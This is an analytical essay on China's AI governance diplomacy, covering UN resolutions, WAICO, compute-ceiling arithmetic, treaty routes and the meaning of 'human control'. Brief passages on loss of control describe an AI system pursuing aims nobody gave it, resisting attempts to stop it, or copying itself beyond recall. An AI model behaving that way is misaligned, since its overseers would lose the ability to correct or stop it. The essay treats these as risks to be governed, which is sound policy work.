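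Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is the widest agreement China has won on equal development, but its wording is weaker than the Initiative's. The Assembly says that all member states should have "equal opportunities" at every stage of AI, from design and development to use and retirement. This includes building AI, but as an opportunity rather than a right. The phrase appears in the preamble, and the same sentence asks for respect for intellectual property. Technology is to be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share anything. The resolution leaves out military AI and provides no new money.

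The Assembly notes with concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development, which is probably an unnamed reference to sanctions. Washington could accept this wording because it considers its own controls lawful. The Assembly also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems, provided that they are "safe, secure and trustworthy". This condition matters for a capability limit because the call would not cover a system that fails an agreed safety test.

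In September 2024 Wang presented China's plan for carrying out the resolution, with ten actions in five areas. China offered to help other countries with AI infrastructure, joint research on models, language data and testing methods, and to hold ten workshops by the end of 2025. Nearly 40 countries had joined the first, in Shanghai. Wang repeated the demand for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" and warned that AI must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony".

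On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and other ministries released a further plan. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, ranging from data and open-source software to ethics. One promises "inclusive access to AI computing power", which would help countries build as well as use AI, though Xinhua's account gives no budget or quantity of computing power. The consultancy Trivium China notes in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) that the plan never names WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

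Xi made more specific promises on the same day. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It will let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, 5,000 places come to 38 each, or fewer than eight a year. That could help a small weather service or a regulator with three staff, but it will not produce a national AI industry. The countries given access to MAZU will receive a finished system to use.

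These offers would not take any country to the frontier, and China would struggle to do that even if it wanted to, because it is short of the most advanced chips. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably matter more than the places on training courses. A government or company can build on them without paying to train a model from scratch. Ng and Chan report that people in the developing world often find these models appealing and cheaper than American ones, most of which are closed.

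### Aid, exports and dependence

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that this generosity serves Chinese exports. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. They say China can spread its rules by writing technical standards in international bodies, making agreements with regional groups, and bundling rules with equipment, and they think bundling matters most. They count more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure that Chinese companies have invested in or contracted across 106 countries since 2017.

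A ministry that buys Chinese servers and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations because it is convenient. Chinese models already comply with such rules, while American companies would have to build a special version, censor their products or leave the market. Each Chinese sale would then make the next one easier, and the rules would shut out competitors without a formal ban.

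The mechanism is plausible, and Wong and Fedasiuk point to joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, two of its closest partners. They give less evidence that the cycle is already under way elsewhere. Most of their claims are about what "may" or "could" happen, and they allow that Chinese engagement so far may have been "more performative than substantive". They concede that a nearly complete package may attract countries that have few regulators and want industrial uses quickly. They recommend that the United States take part in writing international rules, since controls that slow China do nothing for the markets where it is already selling.

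The usual reply is that cheap access meets a real need, whatever the supplier's motive. A health ministry that cannot afford an American subscription is better off with a free Chinese model than with none. The US government seems to accept that the demand exists. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that it plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models, as use of Chinese ones grows in parts of the developing world.

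Most export promotion helps somebody, so China's motive matters less than whether a country can later change supplier. A country can keep running a downloaded model if relations with Beijing deteriorate, although the model will retain political biases from its training. Leaving a Chinese-built data centre with Chinese maintenance and software is much harder. The Fudan centre says that cooperation must go beyond buying equipment and short training courses, and should avoid creating "new technological dependence" (新的技术依附). By that standard, the training places look inadequate. The promised local computing power is potentially the most valuable part of the offer, and also the part most likely to create dependence.

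The popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a commercial reason to be wary of limits on release. Companies can't recall weights once they publish them, so a rule against releasing systems with dangerous abilities would most affect companies that publish weights. In July 2026, during the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the largest open-source model. A strict release limit would stop such models before it stopped a closed American service that could filter its users' requests.

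### Would a ceiling freeze inequality?

The equal-rights claim leads to a serious argument against capability limits. Xi's warning against "new historical injustice in AI" points towards this argument.

1. The most capable AI brings lasting wealth and power.
2. Only a few countries can build it today.
3. A ceiling at today's frontier would let those countries keep what they have.
4. Countries below the ceiling could not catch up.
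5. A rule that locks in unequal positions violates the equal right to develop AI.

Power depends only partly on having the most capable AI. Electricity enriched many countries that never invented a generator, and a farmer may gain more from a modest model in the local language than from a frontier model in English. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* holds that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming at "artificial general intelligence", meaning systems that match people across most tasks. If so, a ceiling on AI capability would hold China back less than its rhetoric suggests. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence. And if AI systems start doing much of the research that improves AI, the leaders' advantage could grow very quickly.

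There is good evidence that only a few countries can build frontier models. By June 2025, Epoch AI, an American research institute that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers in the United States, China and France. Its estimates for 2025 showed only American companies above 10^26 operations. The largest training runs have grown since, so a limit on training computation set at today's frontier would be higher than either figure.

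If governments had agreed in mid-2025 on a ceiling of 10^26 operations, American companies would have had to stop scaling up at once, while a Chinese developer at 10^25 could have grown tenfold before reaching the limit. Epoch has estimated that the compute behind leading models grows four to five times a year. At the lower rate, the Chinese developer would have caught up in about 20 months. Without the ceiling, the tenfold gap would have remained if both sides had grown at the same speed. The rule would not have affected the other 190 countries for years, because none of their developers was near the limit.

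A uniform ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others close the gap, so the argument that limits freeze inequality is wrong, or at least incomplete. Washington, whose officials want to protect a lead, would seem to have more reason than Beijing to make that argument. China has long resisted equal absolute limits on carbon emissions because poor countries need to burn more fuel to grow, but a country can benefit greatly from AI without training a frontier model.

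The argument is much stronger when access to chips is considered. Take a developer at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the ceiling in the example. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches the ceiling in a little over three years. If export controls or poverty hold its growth to 50 percent a year, it needs more than eleven. A treaty that capped everyone while leaving American chip controls in place would come close to the freeze that critics fear, because the controls would keep most countries from ever reaching the cap. But the export controls would cause that freeze, and they already have this effect without a treaty.

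Better methods make up for some of the missing chips. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, a small chunk of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model performed close to the leading American models of its day. A compute ceiling would leave room for such gains, but the leading developers improve their methods too, and they have far more chips for testing ideas.

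Besides their models, the leaders would keep their paying users, experienced staff and large stocks of chips, so if the treaty collapsed they could pass the ceiling within months, while other countries were still buying equipment. Governments would also have to decide what to do about any model already above the ceiling. If the owners could keep theirs while nobody else could build one, the rule would be openly unequal, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five states as nuclear-weapon states.

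Whether a ceiling violates an equal right depends on what the right guarantees. If it guarantees equal permission, a uniform ceiling respects it, because it binds every state alike. If it guarantees each country the chance to go as far as its talent allows, any ceiling violates it, even one that China set for itself. The Initiative's demand for "equal rules" favours the first reading. Its opposition to obstructing other countries could support either reading.

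The effect on latecomers also depends on the form of the limit. A conditional halt may be harder on them than a fixed ceiling, because rich companies can afford the safety tests and may help to design them. A poor country would need access to testers it trusts. A ban on one catastrophic ability raises the least difficulty, since no country's development depends on an AI system that can design plagues. Some Chinese advocates of equal development already accept this. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, an English summary of an analysis by China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, presents development as a human right and attacks American export controls. It also lists joint governance of "bioweapon-enabling models" among the areas where China and the United States could still cooperate.

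A ceiling's level and date also matter. One imposed a year before China reaches the frontier leaves the United States ahead until Chinese developers catch up, while one imposed a year later may keep the two countries even. No formula for equality can settle the level and date, so governments would have to negotiate them, and those without frontier developers would want a say.

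## The United Nations as the main channel

Countries without frontier AI developers have a seat and a vote in the UN General Assembly, so many of them want governments to negotiate AI rules there. China also says the UN is the right place, but its position on what the UN should do has changed since 2023.

### From an institution to a channel

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's ambassador supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting guiding principles (Zhang, 2023, *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council Briefing*). Three months later, in the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further and supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". In the Chinese text, China "actively" supports "discussing the establishment" (讨论成立) of one, which commits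 it only to talks, although the English suggests that the discussions should lead to an institution. Even so, nothing else in the Initiative or the Action Plan comes as close to proposing an authority that could run a capability limit.

By July 2024 China's wording had changed. In the Shanghai Declaration, China supported the UN as the "main channel". The Action Plan, published a year later by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, used the same phrase but left out the institution. It called instead for the "establishment and early operation" of two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the day the plan came out, Li Qiang proposed an institution outside the UN, which became WAICO. António Guterres, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, called WAICO the "natural development" of the Initiative, according to the United Nations.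 That description overstates the continuity, because the Initiative placed the institution within the UN framework, while WAICO is a separate organisation whose founders promise to support the UN's work.

The change removed the only reference in China's position to a UN body with power to govern AI. China instead backed two bodies that other governments had already agreed to create. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces both to a UN advisory group, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in September 2024. The group thought it was too early for an international AI agency. Member states accepted the two proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact, so China was partly following other governments. But China can put its own resolutions before the General Assembly, as it did in 2024 on capacity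 building, and there is no sign that it ever drafted one to create the institution it had mentioned.

Since September 2025 Chinese officials have also placed AI within a wider doctrine, the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in Tianjin at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic grouping. Its five principles are sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real action. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, applied them to AI later that month. Ma linked sovereign equality to every country's right to develop AI, and the rule of law to resistance to "overstretching" national security. He placed the UN's role as main channel under multilateralism, with the aim of "gradually building" a framework that enjoys broad consensus. The initiative adds no new mechanism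 for AI.

A government white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, followed in June 2026. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) links the white paper to preparations for WAICO. China Daily reported that Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's planning agency, reaffirmed support for the UN at the press conference.

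### What the Assembly allowed the two bodies to do

The General Assembly set the terms of both bodies in Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, which limits how far any one government can influence the Panel's work.

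The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. It could report that models above a certain size had shown a dangerous ability, but it could not tell governments to ban them. It reviews existing research, and the Assembly gave it no power to test models or demand records from companies, so it has no way to obtain an alarming result that a developer keeps private.

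The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil groups for up to two days a year. The Assembly described it as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and listed seven themes, including safe systems, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. States do not negotiate the summary, so it does not commit them to anything.

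The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are also to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. These understandings would be the nearest thing to a text agreed between governments, but they would not be law, because the Assembly cannot give its own bodies a power to bind that it lacks. At the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

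Both are limited to "the non-military domain", so a threshold based on their work would exclude models built for armed forces. The division between military and non-military AI is hard to maintain. Guterres told the first Dialogue that "the same models and chips" had already moved onto the battlefield.

A body that is not allowed to prescribe policy can still help make a treaty possible. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, works under a very similar rule. It published its first assessment in 1990, and states signed the UN climate convention two years later.

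### The first report and the first session

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States voted against the appointments, though it had let the founding resolution pass without a vote.

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July, ahead of a full one due in 2027. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users (United Nations, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the Panel's findings. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months,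 while reliable methods of control lag behind. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the evidence.

In Geneva, Song Haitao, a Chinese member, presented the report's chapter on governance. Song said that measurement could no longer keep up with the pace of AI, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the interpreters' English at the opening session. The report gives governments a reason to want a limit, but also a reason to doubt that they could measure when a system had crossed it.

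The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that governments were the only group in the preparatory consultations to rank capacity building first among their priorities, and that most other groups ranked safety first.

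Many of the speeches followed that pattern. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and called AI "first and foremost a development issue". El Salvador's vice president said the challenge was not to slow technological progress. But some small states wanted more law. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were "not enough" and asked for enforceable rules that inspectors could audit. Luxembourg's prime minister was ready for binding rules on military AI wherever voluntary ones fell short. Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify risks, which was about as close as anyone came on the opening day to describing a capability limit.

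China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, made three proposals, on AI for all, open-source cooperation and joint governance. Li repeated that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and cited the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as proof that open models lower costs. Li addressed safety in the third proposal, mentioning "unforeseen risk and challenges" without naming one, and offering ethics reviews and "standards, and norms based on broad international consensus". Li did not mention the 2023 idea of a UN institution. This matches the University of Lodz's *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), which describes Chinese diplomacy at the UN as presenting AI above all as a development equaliser.

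In a separate speech on the AI divide, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked governments to keep the UN as the main channel and to focus on capacity building (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

The boldest wording came from Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which it co-chairs with China and which has about eighty members, by Basu's count. The group claimed for all countries an "equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI", whereas the Initiative covers only "develop and use". A right to design systems would complicate any treaty that forbids certain designs, even one that forbids them to every country. In the same statement, the group also proposed that countries share safety-testing data, which a binding limit would require.

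The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of convergence that the co-chairs later recorded: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, for which the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform". The co-chairs did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk in any of the four.

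### A treaty or a Security Council decision

The UN can bind its members on AI in two ways, through a negotiated treaty or through a decision of the Security Council.

To make a treaty, the General Assembly would normally call a conference or set up a drafting committee. Delegates settle a text, the conference or the Assembly adopts it, and each state then decides whether to ratify. A single state can block adoption only if the negotiators have chosen to work by consensus. They did so for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. China abstained, partly because it objected to adopting an arms treaty by vote, but joined the treaty in 2020.

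A state can already protect its sovereignty by staying out of a treaty it dislikes. The "consensus-based decision-making" that China asks for in the Initiative would also let that state, during treaty talks, stop others from binding themselves. The objecting state has a fair claim to that power mainly when the treaty would penalise states outside it, for instance by cutting off their supply of chips.

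A vote can adopt a treaty over a country's objection, but it can't make the countries that matter most join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI limit without the United States and China would have the same defect. Negotiators could make the limit take effect only once both have ratified it, but then either could block it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests must be ratified by 44 named states before it can take effect. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and it is still not in force.

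The Security Council is quicker. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the five permanent members, who can abstain without blocking it. The Council must first find a threat to international peace. In 2004 it used this power to pass something close to general legislation, Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. China voted for it. A similar decision could oblige every state, including those that had refused to sign any treaty, to forbid the release of AI systems that help people design pathogens.

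Strict consensus would rule out limits imposed by the Security Council, where nine governments can bind 193. China has never applied the principle that far, and as a permanent member it has little reason to. The veto gives the five permanent members the protection that consensus would give every state. The United States or China could block a limit and later veto any penalty for breaking it, but Brazil or Nigeria could not. Several developing countries objected in 2004 to fifteen states making law for the rest, and they would probably object again. According to Fox News, Guterres has complained that vetoes have gridlocked the Council and that its permanent membership does not "give voice to the whole world".

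### The American refusal

The United States, which also holds a veto, does not want the UN to govern AI at all. In a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS connects this to the AI Action Plan of that July, in which the administration criticised international bodies for favouring "burdensome regulations" and being open to growing Chinese influence. Kratsios also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", a view that leaves no reason for limits meant to address that risk.

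The United States also argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. This is very close to China's claim that each state may set its own rules, but the United States concludes from it that the UN should stay out.

Parts of the American position are less absolute than the slogans. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. But the government stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue two days later, although Microsoft and Meta took part. Kratsios repeated his rejection in New Delhi the following February. Washington sent a working-level delegation to the Geneva session in July, and its speaker talked about adoption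 and economic growth.

Beijing can call for UN governance every year without having to accept or refuse a binding limit, because the United States would block one first. As a result, nobody can tell from China's speeches how it would vote on a draft.

### Delay or legitimacy

Sceptics think China emphasises the UN to put off limits while getting credit for wanting rules, and that it favours a forum with 193 members because such a forum moves slowly. CSIS thinks the Communist Party wants to blunt American leadership in AI and gain soft power, and Basu describes the UN as a body that Beijing "increasingly believes it can control". China's own proposals give some support to the charge of delay. In the Initiative, China asks for "a gradual approach" alongside consensus, and in Geneva it proposed nothing with a number or a deadline.

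The claim about control is weaker, because most of the Panel's members come from neither China nor its close partners, and one of its chairs openly warns of catastrophe. There is also no draft limit to delay, since no government has put one before the UN.

Defenders of the UN as the main channel start with the question of who would have to obey the rules. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Algeria's minister called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive platform", and many other developing countries agree. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from the Fudan research centre, points out that leaders of both the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization have endorsed a central role for the UN. Yao also wants governments to draw "clear red lines on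 security issues" while leaving room for differences over development. A Chinese scholar can therefore favour both the UN and firm limits, although Yao does not say which AI abilities the red lines should exclude.

Universal membership also has a practical use. The United States and China could agree a ceiling on training compute, and for a while it would cover most of the world's large AI supercomputers. But other countries are building computing capacity too. In Geneva, Saudi Arabia's minister spoke of reaching 6 gigawatts in the next few years, and Kazakhstan's minister spoke of a data-centre project of at least 1 gigawatt. A company could escape a two-power ceiling by training its model in a third country, unless that country had also accepted the ceiling.

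The climate talks offer each side some support. Chinese officials have long called the UN climate convention the "main channel" for those talks as well, and its parties decide by consensus. They did not agree on binding emissions cuts until 1997, and those cuts applied only to developed countries. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target. If AI talks went the same way, each government would choose its own ceiling, and the one with the most ambitious AI plans could set its ceiling high.

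Experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as dangerous incidents involving open-weight models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for the two strongest powers starting and the UN following. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. After other states had won changes, the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, by 95 votes to four, and governments began signing it within weeks. Beijing, which did not yet hold China's seat at the UN, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and stayed out until 1992.

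## How the texts describe risk and human control

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could spread beyond its two sponsors partly because a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to define, so everyone knew what the treaty forbade. A treaty limiting AI capabilities would need a danger that governments could describe almost as exactly. China describes the dangers of AI in sixteen passages of the Initiative and in the six sentences of the Action Plan's tenth point, the only point devoted to safety.

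### Who has to do what

In the official English versions, both from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, these passages contain the following risks, verbs and actors.

| Place | Risk named | Verb | Who must act | Threshold, deadline or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, preamble 1 | "unpredictable risks", no example | none (a statement of fact) | nobody | none |
| 2023, preamble 2 | security in general | "commit to", "put equal emphasis on" | all countries | none |
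| 2023, preamble 3 | risks in general | "prevent", "develop" norms | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 1 | harm to "social security" | "ensuring" | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 2 | manipulated opinion, disinformation, interference | "oppose" | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 3 | misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime | "prevent and fight against" | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 3 | military AI | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" | all countries, "especially major countries" | none |
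| 2023, proposal 5 | unspecified risks, sorted by level | "promote" testing, "carry out" tiered management | "we" | levels mentioned, none defined |
| 2023, proposal 5 | loss of human control, opaque systems, bad data | "improve", "ensure", "build" | "R&D entities" | "always", but no test |
| 2023, proposal 6 | threats to privacy and data security | "establish and improve" laws, "ensure" | "we" | "gradually" |
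| 2023, proposal 6 | theft and leaking of personal information | "oppose" | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 7 | bias and discrimination | "avoid" | "we" | none |
| 2023, proposal 8 | ethical concerns | "establish", "clarify", "address" | "we" | "in a timely manner"; accountability without penalties |
| 2023, proposal 9 | risks in general | "conduct" assessments | "we" | "a gradual approach" |
| 2023, proposal 10 | "AI risks" | "encourage" the use of AI against them | "we" | none |
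| 2023, proposal 11 | "major issues" of security | "support" discussions | "we" | none |
| 2025, point 10, sentence 1 | risks in general | "conduct" assessment, "propose" measures | "we" | "timely" |
| 2025, point 10, sentence 2 | "safety risks and threats" | "explore" tiers, "build" testing, "promote" sharing of information | "we" | tiers mentioned, none defined |
| 2025, point 10, sentence 3 | weak protection of data | "improve", "strengthen" | "we" | none |
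| 2025, point 10, sentence 4 | opaque or unsafe systems | "increase" research spending, "implement", "enhance" | "we" | none |
| 2025, point 10, sentence 5 | misuse and abuse | "explore" ways of tracing AI services | "we" | none |
| 2025, point 10, sentence 6 | none in particular | "advocate" platforms, "promote" cooperation | "we" | none |

China attaches no number, date or penalty to any of these. Both documents come closest to a threshold when they propose testing systems by risk level and managing them in tiers. A working limit would need levels of that kind, which the documents leave room for but don't define.

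The texts are just as vague about who should act. "We" might mean China, all governments or everyone who reads the document. The Chinese text of point ten has no subject, which is common in official Chinese, and the translators added "we need to" six times. The verbs are also weaker in the second document. The Initiative uses "ensure" or "ensuring" in three of its risk passages, while point ten uses neither and uses "explore" twice. A promise to explore tiered management commits no one to adopting it. "Social security" in the first proposal is a translation of 社会安全, which means the safety of society, not pensions.

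The texts use a strong verb for a named actor below the level of the state only once, when they say that developers, or "R&D entities", should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Taken literally, this bars developers from building any system, whatever its size, if they can't guarantee control over it. If Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, is right that science cannot yet rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI, literal compliance might already mean stopping work on frontier systems. Chinese officials evidently don't read the sentence that way, since they hold up DeepSeek and Qwen as national successes. Because China sets no test for control, each developer decides whether it has complied.

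### Human control drops out and comes back

Two years later, the Action Plan omits that sentence. The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses only "controllability", once in the opening paragraph and once among the guiding principles. The Chinese version uses "controllability" (可控性) and "safe and controllable" (安全可控), but neither "human control" (人类控制) nor "loss of control" (失控).

In the 2023 preamble, China wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) lists the same four qualities as nouns, as does the Plan a year later. The Chinese wording changes slightly, from making AI technology controllable in 2023 to making AI's "development" (其发展) controllable in the Plan. A government can control an industry's development, through licences and budgets for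 instance, without knowing whether it could stop a particular system.

Chinese experts were still worried about AI risks after the Plan was released. Seven weeks later, on 15 September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, released a much more detailed document. SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, records the release in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. According to Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), the framework covers nearly thirty risks, and an appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first. It recommends a human control system at "critical stages" so that people keep the final decision, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for "extreme situations".

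A circuit breaker is more concrete than anything in the diplomatic texts, since an inspector could at least check whether one exists. But it limits what happens after something goes wrong, and leaves developers free to build systems as capable as they like. It also does little against a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

The text comes closer to a capability limit when it discusses weapons. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and calls for developers to keep sensitive data in those fields out of training. Like an ability ban, this is meant to stop a system from acquiring a dangerous ability in the first place. The text also proposes grading systems by level of intelligence, nature of application and scale of application. The first is a measure of capability, at least in name. Ten days after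 the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading scheme into a formal standard.

None of this is binding. Sheehan and Singer read the framework as written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, although the stated purpose of its first version was to carry out the 2023 Initiative. In their view, it lays no groundwork for a specific international agreement. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote in a Chinese-language explainer for experts that the new version had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". So by the autumn of 2025, China's domestic technical guidance included existential risks, but the document it had just presented to the world did not.

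Xi returned to the subject of human control on 17 July 2026, in his speech opening the Shanghai conference. The official English translation is "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chinese wording (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) is the same as in the Initiative, so only the translation is new.

The mention of "loss of control" was a real addition. Near the end, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The English omits this link to the speed of AI's progress. It is the nearest Xi came to tying safeguards to the pace of progress, but he didn't add that developers should slow down when safeguards are late, as a conditional halt would require.

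### What "controllable" can mean

The Chinese adjective *kekong* (可控) means only "able to be controlled" and does not specify by whom, whereas "human control" at least specifies people. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among its possible meanings.

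The preference for domestic technology goes back at least to 2014, when China's banking regulator told banks that "secure and controllable" technology should make up about 75 percent of their IT by 2019, using the same four characters (安全可控) as the Action Plan. Foreign suppliers took this as an instruction to buy Chinese, and the regulator suspended the rules in 2015. On political control, Sheehan and Singer describe the Party as fearing that AI will escape human "and therefore the party's" control. On that view, human control and Party control are hard to separate, because the Party sees itself as the body through which people in China exercise control.

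The meaning of "loss of control" is also unsettled. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese-language work, so it built one from the general meaning of control. It defines control as steering a thing and keeping it within bounds, which requires a clear and accurate assessment of the thing and the means to correct its course. Loss of control has two dimensions: the thing stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it.

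A system can go out of control in one of these ways without the other. A delivery robot that ignores its route is out of control in the first way, even though its owner can still pull out the battery. A trading program that follows its rules but acts too fast for anyone to step in is out of control in the second. AI safety researchers worry most about a system that is out of control in both ways, pursuing aims nobody gave it while resisting attempts to stop it. The glossary also requires accurate assessment. Developers can't fully explain how their large models reach their outputs, so by this standard they arguably control them only in part.

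A hospital in Brazil that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers can switch off its copy, but nobody can recall every copy in the world. Neither the Chinese nor the Brazilian government decides what the model will answer. Yet the hospital depends less on a foreign supplier than it would with an American subscription, which the seller could cancel. The model is controllable in the sense of technological independence, barely controllable in the political sense, and uncontrollable if control means being able to withdraw a dangerous system everywhere. If negotiators put "controllability" into a treaty without defining it, a government could claim to comply by buying domestic chips.

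### One paragraph of Xi's speech

Xi made four observations in Shanghai, and the second deals with risk. It runs to five sentences in English and four in Chinese.

It opens with a call to "strengthen risk-awareness" and ensure that AI is "secure and controllable". "Secure" translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. Sheehan and Singer point out that this blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with a much wider set of Chinese concerns, from hacking to politically sensitive content. The Plan's translators rendered the same word as "safety", so English readers may see a change of subject that is not in the Chinese text.

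Xi asked how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, and later in the speech said that "AI should be a trusted tool for humanity". The earlier question is odd if AI is a tool, because a tool has an owner and no aims of its own.

The next sentence in the Chinese text, which the translators split in two, begins with "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks arise inside the technology, while the others come from its use or its effects on society. "Derivative" would be a closer translation than "secondary", which wrongly implies that these risks matter less. Two days before the speech, Xinhua listed hallucination (confident false answers) and the "black box" problem as inherent risks of large models, and lagging laws, misuse and manipulation as derivative ones. It put loss of control in neither group. In the speech, though, Xi moved from inherent risks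 to human control within a single sentence, which suggests that the two belong together.

In this part, the English translation is firmer than the Chinese in one place and weaker in another. It says "we should put in place" laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, while in the Chinese, countries should "promote the building of" (推动构建) them. It also says "strengthen the line of security", while the Chinese has a "safety bottom line" (安全底线). A bottom line is a minimum that nobody may go below, and the internet regulator used the same term that day in its text on AI agents. The term implies a limit, but neither Xi nor the regulator said where it lies.

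In 2023 China gave developers the duty of ensuring human control. In the speech, the clause on human control has no subject of its own in Chinese, but Xi introduced all four observations with what "all countries" should do. The duty therefore now appears to rest on states, which are the only parties that can join a treaty on AI limits.

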